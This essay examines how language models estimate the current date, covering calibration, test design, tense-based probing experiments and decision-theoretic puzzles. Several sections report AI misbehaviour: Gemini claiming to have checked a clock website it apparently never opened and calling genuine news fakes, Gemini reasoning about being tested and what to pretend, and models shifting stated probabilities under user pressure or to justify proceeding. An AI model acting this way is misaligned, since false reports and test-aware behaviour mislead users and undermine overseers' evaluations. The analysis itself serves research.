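| First | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1.20 | 4.61 | 1.39 |
| Third | 0.2 | 1.61 | 4.61 | 1.39 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 1.39 |
| Average over all runs | | 1.28 | 2.78 | 1.39 |

On any day in the first quarter, the overconfident model looks nearly perfect and the calibrated one looks hesitant. Over the whole deployment, the calibrated model's average loss is

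0.4 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30 ≈ 1.28

The overconfident model's average loss is 0.4 × 0.03 + 0.6 × 4.61, or about 2.78. A model would get a loss of 1.28 if it gave the right quarter a credence of 28% every time, and a loss of 2.78 if it gave it about 6%. By the end of the second quarter, the overconfident model already has the higher average loss, at 1.99 against 1.04. Researchers often test models soon after release, when this kind of overconfidence does not hurt their scores.

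A researcher can collect a model's answers about the date in one day, because their distribution stays the same throughout the deployment unless the company changes the software around the model. But calibration also depends on when people used the model, and that record takes longer than a day to collect. Answers that are well calibrated for a model retired after one year can be badly calibrated for a model retired after three.

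### Naming a single date

Users often want one date instead of a list of credences. Which date is best depends on the cost of being wrong:

- If every wrong answer is equally bad, the model should give the most likely option, or mode.
- If the cost is proportional to the size of the error, it should give the median, the date with half the probability on either side.
- If the cost grows with the square of the error, it should give the mean.

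Suppose the model in the quarterly example has a training cutoff at the end of December 2025 and a release date at the end of August 2026. The most likely quarter is September to November 2026. The median is the end of December 2026, and the mean is the middle of January 2027. If a user asks only for the year, 2026 and 2027 are equally likely to be correct.

Errors in one direction can also do more harm than errors in the other. If a program uses the model to check whether certificates have expired, assuming a date one month too early may do three times as much harm as assuming a date one month too late. The model should then choose the date with three quarters of the probability before it, which is about 23 March 2027.

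Kierland and Monton distinguish a guess from an estimate, which helps explain why the mean is sometimes a strange answer. Guessing that someone has 3.5 children makes no sense, but 3.5 can be a good estimate if the aim is to be close. Similarly, a model might be equally likely to be running in 2026 or, after a revival, in 2036. The mean date is then in 2031, when nobody is using the model, so 2031 would be a poor reply to a user who asks what year it is.

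A calibrated model should still give a range when someone insists on a single date. Even in the busiest quarter, less than half a percent of the runs fall on any given day, so any exact date would be wrong more than 99% of the time. The user also can't tell from a single date whether the error is likely to be a week or a year. The model could answer that the date is probably around the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it falls between late September 2026 and the end of May 2027. If the model gave that answer in every run, the range would contain the true date in 80% of them.

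### How to design a test

A sound test would begin with a fixed set of prompts that contain no dates. Some should ask for the date directly, but others should be ordinary tasks whose answers depend on it, such as working out someone's age, because direct questions about the date are more common in tests than in ordinary use. Researchers also have to check the text around the prompt. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that system prompts and other software around a model can leak later information. It also warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past its stated cutoff. The release date is therefore a firmer starting point for the schedule than the stated cutoff.

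The answers should be distributions, so researchers could ask for a credence in each month or quarter, or for the dates that the model thinks have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having passed. *A calibration benchmark for LLM beliefs* asks for estimates of the number of species in groups of birds at the same three levels. It asks about a genus, its family and its order in separate sessions and checks that a smaller group never gets a higher estimate than a larger group that contains it. A test about dates could check in the same way that a model's credence in "it is before January 2027" never exceeds its credence in "it is before July 2027". An inconsistent pair reveals a mistake even if nobody knows the schedule.

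Reading a model's credences directly from its next-word probabilities is risky. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated* (2024) found that these probabilities were poorly calibrated even in simple cases such as a fair coin. Regardless of the stated chances, GPT-4o mini often picked the first of two options and Llama 3.1 8B often picked the second. Researchers should therefore vary the order of the dates they offer and compare a model's stated credences with how often it gives each date in repeated runs.

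Researchers should then weight the score for each possible date by the number of real runs on that date that had no date in the prompt. Only the developer has exact figures, but monthly totals would be enough. Log loss by quarter is the same for an error of one quarter as for an error of three, so researchers who care about near misses could add the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the average absolute error to whole distributions. They can't calculate the final result until the model retires, and they need results from many models to learn whether the method also works when the length of service is uncertain.

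Fixed prompts test only the model's starting estimate. To test how it uses evidence, researchers would need a second set of prompts, drawn from real conversations in each month of the deployment, with explicit dates removed. If a model does well on the first set and badly on the second, its starting estimate roughly accounts for how long models stay in use, but it fails to adjust that estimate to the evidence in users' messages.

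No published study appears to have run such a test over a whole deployment. The closest work concerns training cutoffs. Van Adrichem and colleagues recorded which year models name and how confident they are in it, but compared the answers with the training cutoff instead of the dates on which people used the models. *LLMLagBench* (2025) uses models' knowledge to estimate when their training data ends and compares the result with the cutoffs that the models and their developers state.

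## What models say and encode about the present date

Researchers can find out which year a model treats as the present by asking it or by looking at how it writes about different years. In August 2026, van Adrichem and colleagues did both. In models that had finished their training, the two methods gave nearly the same year. When the researchers tried to change that year, they could easily change what a model said when asked, but the grammar it used to write about different years mostly stayed the same.

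### A year in the grammar

In 2023, most writers would have continued "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were", and "In 2040 there" with "will". A model trained on their writing learns the same pattern, so its choice of verb shows which years it treats as past. The researchers gave models the words "In [year] there" for a long series of years and recorded the probabilities of "was", "were", "is", "are" and "will" as the next word. The tense-implied year is the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" are together more probable than "was" and "were". The researchers grouped present and future verbs because English often uses the present tense for future events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled".

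They tested 13 base models, which can continue a text but have not been trained to follow instructions. The year implied by the models' verb tenses was, on average, 10 months away from the training cutoff. An older method, which finds the month whose version of a text the model predicts best, was off by 2.7 years on the same models. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error only to 9 months, largely because the estimate for one model, OLMo 2 7B, was January 2029.

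The tense-implied year was too early for eight of the 13 models, right for four and too late for one. With late errors offsetting early ones, the average was about eight months before the cutoff. One likely reason is that people keep writing about a year long after it ends, so training data has the least text about the months just before the cutoff.

Researchers can trace where the habit comes from in the OLMo 2 models, because their maker, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. The institute trained them first on a large collection of web pages and then on a smaller, better one. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each year appeared with each tense in samples of both. Depending on how they counted, the first collection implied that the present was 2017 or 2020, and the second 2023 or 2024. The models' tense-implied years were 2021 and 2022 after training on the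 first collection, and 2023 and 2024 after the second. Later training hardly changed these years.

The researchers also looked for the place in OLMo 2 7B where the year determines the tense. They ran the model on two prompts with different years, copied a small part of its internal activity from one run to the other, and checked whether the verb changed to match. This worked at the year's last token, across a wide range of layers. Copying a random part instead gave the expected tense in only 14% of cases, which is how often both years called for the same tense anyway.

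They compare this to the way models recall facts, such as which country a city is in. The model would associate each year with "past" or "not past", as it associates each city with a country. If that is right, the model doesn't need a separate record of the present to choose a verb, and the tense-implied year would be the point where the association changes from "past" to "not past".

Other knowledge in the same models implies different years. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked the OLMo 2 models about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was current at the cutoff only 4% of the time, and one that used to be correct 81% of the time. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54% of the questions and gave the current answer to 25%. A model that uses verb tenses as if it were 2023 may therefore still name the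 2016 host when asked about the latest Summer Olympics.

### The year a model states

Base models give inconsistent answers when asked directly what year it is. In one test, ten prompts called for the current year, such as the opening of a story set in it. The smaller OLMo 2 model, with a billion parameters, gave years that averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. It assigned a probability of only about 6% to the year it chose.

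Supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a base model on example requests with good answers, changed this. Afterwards, the same model answered 2023 to all ten prompts, with an average probability of 60%. The larger model, with seven billion weights, also answered 2023 every time, with an average probability of 53%. The year 2023 was the cutoff year and the most common year in the fine-tuning examples.

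To separate these influences, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with altered examples. In one version they removed every example containing a number of 1,000 or more, which left 76% of the data and no years. The model still settled on a single year, 2021, but with a probability of only 19%. In other versions they added a constant to every year, and the model's answer shifted with it. When they added 200, the model answered 2223. Learning to follow instructions therefore seems to be enough to give a model one consistent answer, but the years in the examples largely determine what it is.

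This answer is a reasonable estimate of when the training data ends but a poor one of when people use the model. The Allen Institute released its first OLMo 2 models in November 2024, so 2023 was wrong in every conversation users had with them. Under the schedule in the earlier example, the average run takes place 12.5 months after the cutoff. The 13 base models' estimates of the present fall an average of eight months before the cutoff, and a model with that estimate would be off by more than a year and a half on average.

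These results show that a model's first answer doesn't allow for its period of service. Neither task has the model give credences in different dates, so we can't tell whether it would allow for that period if asked.

### Mistakes about the cutoff

A model could try to correct its first answer by starting from its cutoff and adding the usual delay before and during deployment. But many models are also wrong about their cutoffs. *LLMLagBench* tests models with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. It compares the cutoffs that models state with any dates after which their answers become much worse.

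Among the models whose developers had published a cutoff, six named the published month, none named a later one, and at least nine named a date a year or more earlier. Grok 4 gave late 2023 as its cutoff, but xAI gives November 2024, which also fits the model's answers about the news. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B named September 2021, although OpenAI gives July 2024 and the model's knowledge was noticeably worse for events after September 2023. September 2021 was the cutoff of the much older GPT-3.5, so GPT-OSS-120B may be repeating training text about that model.

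If GPT-OSS-120B added 12.5 months to the cutoff it gives, it would estimate the present date as October 2022. The reasoning would be sound, but the estimate would be almost three years earlier than August 2025, when OpenAI released the model.

A model's knowledge may also fade in stages, which makes it hard for the model to identify its own cutoff. On a scale from 0 to 2, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. A model that estimated its cutoff from the first drop alone would place it nearly two years too early. The system prompts that state a reliable cutoff alongside the date therefore supply information the model may lack.

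### Trying to change the year

The simplest way to correct a model is to tell it the year. Van Adrichem and colleagues put "The current year is [year]" in the system prompt and tried every year from 1900 to 2250. Their best results came from the small OLMo 2 model after they had fine-tuned it with a system prompt of this kind. It stated the year in the prompt correctly in 94.6% of cases, compared with 50.7% without the fine-tuning. The year implied by its verb tenses matched the year in the prompt in only 1.7% of cases with the fine-tuning and 1.4% without it.

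The researchers also tested larger and more recent models from two other families, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Each model's full name includes its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Stated year matches the prompt | Tense-implied year matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
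| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Larger models are not consistently better. The largest Qwen model has the best results overall, but Gemma 3 27B does far worse than Gemma 3 12B at repeating the year it was given. In two of the smaller models, the tense followed the prompt more often than the stated year did, slightly more often in one and much more often in the other.

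The 1.7% figure overstates how serious the failure would be in ordinary use. Whatever year the prompt gave, the tense-implied year of the small OLMo 2 models stayed between 2019 and 2030, so at most 12 of the 351 years could have matched, and about six did. When the prompt gave 2029, the tense-implied year was also 2029. Most of the other years, such as 1900, were ones in which nobody will ever use these models, and there is good reason for a model not to treat them as the present year.

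But the tense didn't reliably follow the year in the prompt, even at moderate distances. With 2041 in the prompt, the tense implied 2024, and with 2058 it implied 2030. If the model had been using the stated year to choose its verbs, a later year should have moved the implied year at least as far as 2029 did.

Changing the model itself worked no better at moving both years together. Fine-tuning on examples with shifted years moved the stated year to the target almost perfectly, but the tense-implied year matched the target in only one of eight models. The tense-implied year came within a year of the target for 2041 and fell back to about 2020 for targets in the more distant past. When the researchers directly edited small parts of the weights to change the tense, the tense-implied year came within six years of all eight targets, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. Edits aimed at the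 stated year hit every target but left the tense-implied year between 2020 and 2023.

### One belief or several

These results make it hard to say that such a model has a single belief about what year it is. If a belief is a state inside the model, one state should affect both the year it gives and the tense it uses, but the researchers could change either one without changing the other. They also found no consistent mechanism behind the stated year. When they switched off parts of the larger OLMo 2 model, they found that the parts that mattered for "What is the current year?" differed from those that mattered for "Current year:" or "What is the date today?"

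One could reply that a model's verb tense reflects a habit rather than a belief about the date. In January, many people write the old year on a form without believing it is still last year, and they would correct the mistake if someone pointed it out. On this view, the year the model states is its belief, and the tense is carried over from its training text.

The comparison works only if the model also corrects itself when the year matters. Suppose a system prompt gives the date as March 2028, and a user asks for a short article about the 2027 Rugby World Cup. A model might give the right year when asked and still write that the tournament "will" take place in Australia. This mistake would mislead the reader equally whether it came from a belief or a habit. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested single words and direct answers, not longer tasks, so how often it happens is an open question.

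This matters for measuring how a model falls short of the ideal, though it doesn't affect the ideal reasoner's credence. A model that passes a test of direct questions about the date may fail one that requires it to use the date without being asked for it.

### True dates taken for fiction

The best-known case of a model rejecting the date happened on 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had early access and told the model the date. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model's training data went up to 2024, and it kept replying that the year was still 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, pictures and search results, it called them AI-generated fakes and described the details that supposedly gave them away. He then noticed that he had left the search tool off.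 Once he turned it on, the model found the same news, replied "My internal clock was wrong", apologised and accepted the date.

The model's doubts about the articles were somewhat reasonable, since a user could have fabricated them all. Its certainty that the year was 2024 was much less reasonable, because nobody outside Google could have used Gemini 3 before November 2025. Even more worrying, it reported signs of forgery in pictures that were genuine.

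Search didn't always solve the problem. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, mistook real news for satire. A user who read its reasoning in February 2026 found that in one case it had treated the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence that it was being tested. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, but much of its reasoning was about what to pretend.

Similar complaints about the previous generation appeared on Google's forum for developers. In *Time craziness from the past*, a user told Gemini 2.5 that the date was 29 March 2025. The model said it was May 2024 and called a screenshot of the user's phone "hypothetical". It also claimed to have opened a website that shows the time and read May 2024 there. Presumably it had not opened the site, so a model's report that it has checked the date can be trusted only if it has a working tool.

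Whether a model got the date right depended heavily on the software around it. A user in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date on Google's chat website but insisted it was 2024 in AI Studio, a site for developers. Another user replied that the chat website gives its models tools for looking up such things. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes the same contrast one model generation later. Gemini, working as a programming assistant, added dead links to a user's website and explained that it had thought 2026 was in the future. On the chat website, it supplied current, working links.

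Some models even treat dates before their own cutoff as being in the future. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a September 2025 post by the programmer Simon Willison about Nano Banana, Google's image model. When asked about events in December 2024, the model replied that the date had not come yet, although Google gave its cutoff as June 2025. Such a model can't have based its estimate of the year on how long models stay in service, or even on the latest events in its training data.

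People post such conversations because they find them funny or annoying, so the posts can't show how common the problem was. Measuring that requires choosing the prompts in advance.

### Why deleting the dates didn't help

Google DeepMind researchers used 800 prompts to ask Gemini to summarise documents dated 2026. To find which part of training made the model doubt such dates, they compared Gemini 3 Flash, which doubted them, with the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, which did not.

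They trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 requests from Olmo's fine-tuning data, varying only the answers. The model doubted dates when trained on answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro but not when trained on the answers in Olmo's own data, so the difference had to come from the answers. Tests with answers by two Chinese models, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.5, fitted the same pattern. When the researchers mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random, the doubts increased steadily with Gemini's share.

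Requests that mention dates are a small part of the data, but using Gemini's answers for them and Olmo's for all the others was enough to cause the doubts. Using Olmo's answers for the requests that mention dates and Gemini's for the rest prevented the doubts. Deleting the examples that mention dates and keeping Gemini's other answers had almost no effect.

Deleting an example leaves the model to work out what to do from the examples that remain. Google DeepMind's researchers suggest that doubting dates fits the rest of Gemini's style of answering, so a model that learns the rest tends to doubt dates too. Olmo's answers to the requests about dates, by contrast, gave the model a different way of responding to imitate.

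Van Adrichem and colleagues found much the same when they removed all years from their fine-tuning data. The model still named a year, and only fine-tuning on examples with different years made it name a very different one. A developer who wants a model to expect a date well after its cutoff should therefore include examples in which it does, not just remove those in which it doesn't.

The problem may not be limited to Google's models. After the researchers published their results, a reader ran some quick tests and found that two of Google's Gemma models expressed doubt about dates, but not much more than Qwen 3.5 27B did. Any model's fine-tuning data consists largely of answers from before its release, so any developer could make the same mistake.

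### Asking a model to reason about its position

A model may do better when asked to reason about its situation. For *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*, Phelps gave the same request to three models, one of them in two different programs. All four prompts included the correct date, 9 May 2026.

| Model | What it concluded | How confident it said it was |
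|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The prompt gives the date as 9 May 2026 | About 99% or more |
| Claude Opus 4.7, chat website | It is around 9 May 2026 | High that the prompt says so, medium to high that it is true |
| Claude Opus 4.7, programming tool | It is about 9 May 2026 | Very high, unless someone is deceiving it |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | It is mid-2026, and electricity and the internet still work | 99% |

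GPT-5.5's conclusion would be true even if the date were false, so its confidence isn't evidence of what day it thought it was. Only Claude Opus 4.7 distinguished between what date the prompt gave and whether that date was correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the date without comment, even though Gemini 3 Flash learned to doubt dates from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers in Google DeepMind's experiment. A model may more readily accept a date in the system prompt, next to a long description of Google's products, than one in a document from a user.

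In another session, described in *Can Anthropic's Models Reason Anthropically*, Phelps asked Claude Opus 4.7 for its credence that the conversation was part of an evaluation. Like the question of the date, this is a question about the run's position among other runs. The model started from a prior of 5% to 10%. It treated the question itself as the strongest evidence of an evaluation, because ordinary users rarely ask such things. It treated months of notes about the user's computer as evidence against one, because a tester would have had to invent them, and settled on 35%.

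Phelps then challenged this number in a second prompt, pointing out that testers might send a question like this thousands of times and ordinary users hardly ever, and asking what "naive SIA" would imply. The model estimated about a thousand evaluations for every ordinary conversation with such a question, which gives a credence of 0.999. It rejected this figure as based on the wrong reference class, reasoning that it should compare itself only with runs that had both this kind of question and a detailed personal history, which testers seldom provide. That gave it a range of 0.45 to 0.55, and it settled on 0.45, adding that its first answer had been too low.

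The basic idea is right, but the terms are misleading. The model took the number of runs of each kind as given, so the 0.999 doesn't depend on SIA, and a halfer would accept it too. The correction is ordinary conditioning on the rest of the prompt and doesn't require a new reference class.

The model's figures are less consistent than it claimed. Lowering odds of about 1,000 to 1 to a credence of 0.45 would require the personal history to be about 1,200 times as likely in an ordinary conversation as in an evaluation. But the model also estimated that without the notes its credence would have been 0.55 instead of 0.35, which makes the notes evidence by a factor of only about 2.3. The user's e-mail address and other details could account for some of the gap, but hardly for a factor of 500. The model checked its figures by subtracting one probability from another.

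Phelps interprets the change from 0.35 to 0.45 as the model recognising a flaw in its own reasoning, but it could equally be deference to the user. The second prompt supplied the argument for a higher number and invited the model to admit that it had been "overconfident" or "underconfident". The model also explained the change by saying it had ignored how common such questions are in evaluations, although its first answer had named this as the strongest evidence.

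This transcript shows that a model can produce an argument of this kind, but not how often it would do so or whether 0.45 is a better answer than 0.35. There is no clear right answer to compare the two numbers with, because Phelps was testing the model, but not as part of an organised evaluation. A better experiment would ask the first question in many fresh runs and follow it in half of them with an equally good argument for a lower number. If the model's answers rose in one half and fell by a similar amount in the other, they would mostly reflect what the user seemed to want.

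Anthropic's September 2026 analysis of Claude Mythos 5 contains a stronger warning about such numbers. During its task, the model recognised signs of a real system far less often than separate copies did when shown the same signs out of context. It put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When researchers then asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%, although it had learned nothing new.

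## Acting without knowing the date

The best action is often clear even though nobody has settled what a model's credence about the date should be. Suppose a user asks the model in the earlier deployment, which is equally likely to last 12 or 36 months, whether a certificate has expired. If the model assumes it is in its first year, it will answer correctly only if that is true. A wrong answer costs the user $3, and looking at a clock costs one cent. A halfer who uses SSA is 2/3 confident that it is the first year, so the expected loss from assuming it is $1. A thirder who uses SIA is only 1/2 confident, so the expected loss is $1.50. Both should look at the clock. They would disagree only if looking cost between $1 and $1.50.

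The choice is harder when a model makes it in many runs and the results combine, because the value of the choice in one run then depends on the choices made in the others. Game theorists encountered this difficulty in a puzzle about a driver.

### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The highway has two exits that he can't tell apart, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel (payoff 1).

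He has to use the same plan at both exits. If he always leaves the highway he gets 0, and if he never does he gets 1. He does better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability *q* at each exit, his expected payoff is

4*q*(1 − *q*) + *q*² = 4*q* − 3*q*²

This is highest when *q* is 2/3, so he should plan to exit with probability 1/3, for an expected payoff of 4/3.

Now he reaches an exit. Under his plan he is certain to reach the first exit and has a 2/3 chance of reaching the second, so his credence that this is the first should be 1/(1 + 2/3), or 0.6. If he reconsiders the plan for this exit and any later one, continuing with probability *q* is worth

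0.6(4*q* − 3*q*²) + 0.4(4 − 3*q*)

This is highest when *q* is 1/3. He now wants to exit with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3, although he always knew he would reach an exit. If he did this at every exit, his expected payoff would fall to 1. The only plan he would not want to revise on the road is to exit with probability 5/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) reply that there is no paradox. At an exit, the driver can decide only what to do there, so he should treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. Suppose he expects to follow the original plan at the other exit. If he leaves now, his expected payoff is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues, his expected payoff is 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 from the first exit and 1 from the second. Continuing therefore has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Since the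 two options are equal, he has no reason to abandon the plan.

The reply depends on the credence of 0.6, which comes from counting exits the way a thirder counts wakings. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a halfer's method, which divides the probability of each complete trip equally among the exits on it. This gives the driver a credence of 2/3 that he is at the first exit. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and leaving is worth 4/3, so he would always continue and end up at the motel.

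In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a response to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) accept that the driver might control only his present action, but see no reason to regard this as the only correct assumption. They ask why he shouldn't treat a change of mind now as evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. Their doubt is even more reasonable for a language model, because two runs with the same prompt also have the same weights.

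Treating the other choices as fixed can also leave a bad rule in place. A LessWrong post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver* points out that a choice can pass the test of Aumann and his colleagues without being the best plan. For example, if every run writes dates in an outdated format, a run that switches alone only creates confusion, even if everyone would benefit if all the runs switched.

A developer can avoid this problem by comparing complete plans before release. Piccione and Rubinstein mention J. R. Isbell's older interpretation of such puzzles, in which the decision-maker is an organisation. Its many agents have the same interests, act on different occasions and need simple instructions. A developer and the runs of its model fit this description well. Piccione and Rubinstein disagree with several of their critics about how the driver should reason on the road, but they call keeping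 to the best advance plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

### A bet on the first year

A bet on the date shows how an advance plan can settle a choice without settling a credence. Suppose someone offers every run a ticket that pays $1 if the run is taking place in the first year of the deployment. The model has a million runs a month, all with the same prompt, and all gains and losses go to one account. If the deployment is short, 12 million tickets win. If it is long, 12 million win and 24 million lose. At a price of *x* dollars, the expected total in millions of dollars is

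1/2 × 12(1 − *x*) + 1/2 × [12(1 − *x*) − 24*x*] = 12 − 24*x*

The break-even price is therefore 1/2. But suppose that the seller draws one run at random at the end of each deployment and settles only that run's bet. The expected result is then

1/2 × (1 − *x*) + 1/2 × (1/3 − *x*) = 2/3 − *x*

and the break-even price is 2/3. The two prices match the two calibrated credences found earlier by pooling all runs and by averaging model by model. Someone who sets the rule in advance needs to know only how the bets pay out and how likely each length of deployment is.

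A run that works out the price for itself needs both a credence and a decision theory. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would cause, while evidential decision theory evaluates it by what one should expect to happen given that one does it. The theories differ here because buying a ticket in one run doesn't cause any other run to buy one, but is strong evidence that the others do. The table gives the highest price each kind of reasoner would pay.

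| Rule for credences | Decision theory | Every bet counts | One random bet counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | Causal | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SSA | Evidential | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SIA | Evidential | 0.4 | 1/2 |
| SSA | Causal | 2/3 | 5/6 |

When every bet counts, a causal reasoner considers only its own ticket and pays its credence in the first year, which is 1/2 under SIA and 2/3 under SSA. An evidential reasoner who uses SSA gives the two lengths equal credence, but assumes that if it buys, so do the other runs, 12 million in total or 36 million. This repeats the advance calculation and gives 1/2. An evidential reasoner who uses SIA counts the extra runs twice. It already gives the long deployment a credence of 3/4 because of them, and then it also multiplies the losses by them:

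1/4 × 12(1 − *x*) + 3/4 × [12(1 − *x*) − 24*x*] = 12 − 30*x*

This is zero when *x* is 0.4. An SSA user who reasons causally never counts the extra runs at all.

Both mistakes can be expensive. At 60 cents a ticket, runs that combine SSA with causal reasoning all buy, and the account loses an average of $2.4 million. At 45 cents, runs that combine SIA with evidential reasoning all refuse, and the account misses an average gain of $1.2 million.

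When only one random bet counts, a causal reasoner has to allow for the chance that its own bet is the one drawn, which is a third as high in a long deployment. Under SIA, this exactly cancels the higher credence in a long deployment, so the price is 2/3. Under SSA, it turns equal odds into three to one for the short deployment, so the price is 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 5/6. In both versions of the bet, the combinations that match the advance plan are SIA with causal reasoning and SSA with evidential reasoning, so we can't tell from good choices about such bets which of the two a run uses.

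### Dutch books

Some philosophers have tried to settle what Sleeping Beauty's credence should be with a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) sets out the best-known example, which Christopher Hitchcock published in 2004.

| Bet | Result if heads | Result if tails |
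|---|---|---|
| Sunday: costs 15, pays 30 if tails | −15 | +15 |
| Monday: costs 10, pays 20 if heads | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday: the same bet as on Monday | Beauty is asleep | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

A halfer who reasons causally considers each bet fair, and would accept them all if the bookmaker improved each one slightly. A thirder refuses the bet on waking, because a 1/3 chance of 20 isn't worth 10.

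A halfer who reasons evidentially also refuses the bet. She assumes that if she accepts, she will accept on both days after tails and lose 20, but gain only 10 after heads. Draper and Pust (2008) therefore constructed another Dutch book in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, in which Beauty learns that it is Monday before the second bet. It works against Lewis's kind of halfer, whichever decision theory she uses, but not against double halfers, whose credence in heads stays at 1/2 after they learn that it is Monday.

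A fair Dutch book can't depend on information that Beauty lacks. Hitchcock showed why with a set of bets against a thirder. On Sunday she pays 15 for a bet that returns 30 on heads, and on Monday she pays 20 for one that returns 30 on tails. She loses 5 either way. But the bookmaker has to know that it is Monday, or he would sell her the second bet twice after tails. Similarly, a user with a calendar can win bets about the date against a run without one, but that doesn't show that the run reasoned badly.

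Conitzer reports a proof by Briggs that thirders who reason causally and halfers who reason evidentially are safe from fair Dutch books. These two combinations also gave the right prices for the first-year bet. Both results hold because each combination counts the number of wakings exactly once. However, the proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking.

Conitzer's own Dutch book drops this assumption. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. One coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. Another decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. On Sunday, she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey. If she takes every bet, she loses 2 however the coins land. If Tuesday's room is grey, she gains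 22 on the Sunday bet and loses 24 on Monday's. If it isn't, she loses 20 on the Sunday bet and gains 9 on each of the other two.

If she wakes in a white room, halfers and thirders agree that her credence in "opposite" should be 2/3. A causal reasoner refuses the bet, because its expected payout is 2/3 × 33 = 22, which is less than its price of 24. An evidential reasoner thinks that if she accepts in a white room, she would also accept in a black one, because nothing about the colours gives her a reason to choose differently. Her expected gain is then 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she accepts, and the Dutch book works against her. Her calculation omits the case in which Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey, because a white room rules it out, but in that case accepting the bet in a black room loses money.

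Most runs of a language model are in a similar position, since their prompts differ in details irrelevant to the choice, such as a customer's name. In the first-year bet, a halfer who follows Meacham's rule has a credence of nearly 3/4 in the long deployment if its prompt is a rare one. If it also takes its own purchase as evidence that all the runs with similar prompts buy, it counts the extra runs twice and will pay only about 40 cents. An evidential halfer is therefore safe only if it treats its choice as evidence about runs with exactly its own prompt. As Conitzer argues, that restriction is hard to defend when the difference between the prompts clearly doesn't affect the decision.

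The Dutch books still don't settle what Beauty should believe. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* argues that a halfer can be vulnerable to a Dutch book without being irrational. In *Bayesian Beauty*, Milano agrees with the thirders, arguing that their answer satisfies the standard principles of rationality once one represents the problem correctly.

Conitzer shows that causal thirders maximise the expected total when payoffs simply add up, which counts in favour of 1/3. Conitzer concedes that a halfer could reply that Beauty, once awake, should do what is best according to her present beliefs, even if this lowers the total she could have expected on Sunday. To connect choices more closely to beliefs, Conitzer imagines a Beauty who cares only about the next few moments and receives her winnings at once, in chocolate, so that what she does at other wakings makes no difference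 to her. But we may learn little more from such a restricted example than from the original puzzle.

### Choosing a policy without a credence

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, proposes a way to make decisions without self-locating credences. The agent starts from its goals, the probability an outside observer would give each world, and the fact that identical copies will decide alike. It then chooses the policy with the best expected result.

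In Armstrong's main example, Beauty can buy a coupon at each waking that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she wants the largest total, a price of *x* gives an expected result of

1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x* = 1 − 3*x*/2

so she should buy at any price below 2/3. If she instead cares about the average result per waking, she should pay no more than 1/2. The thirder's and halfer's numbers both reappear, but as consequences of different goals. If Beauty's average also includes the welfare of other people, the price rises from 1/2 towards 2/3 as their number grows, just as SSA approaches SIA when the reference class gets larger. Whom to include is now a question about what she values.

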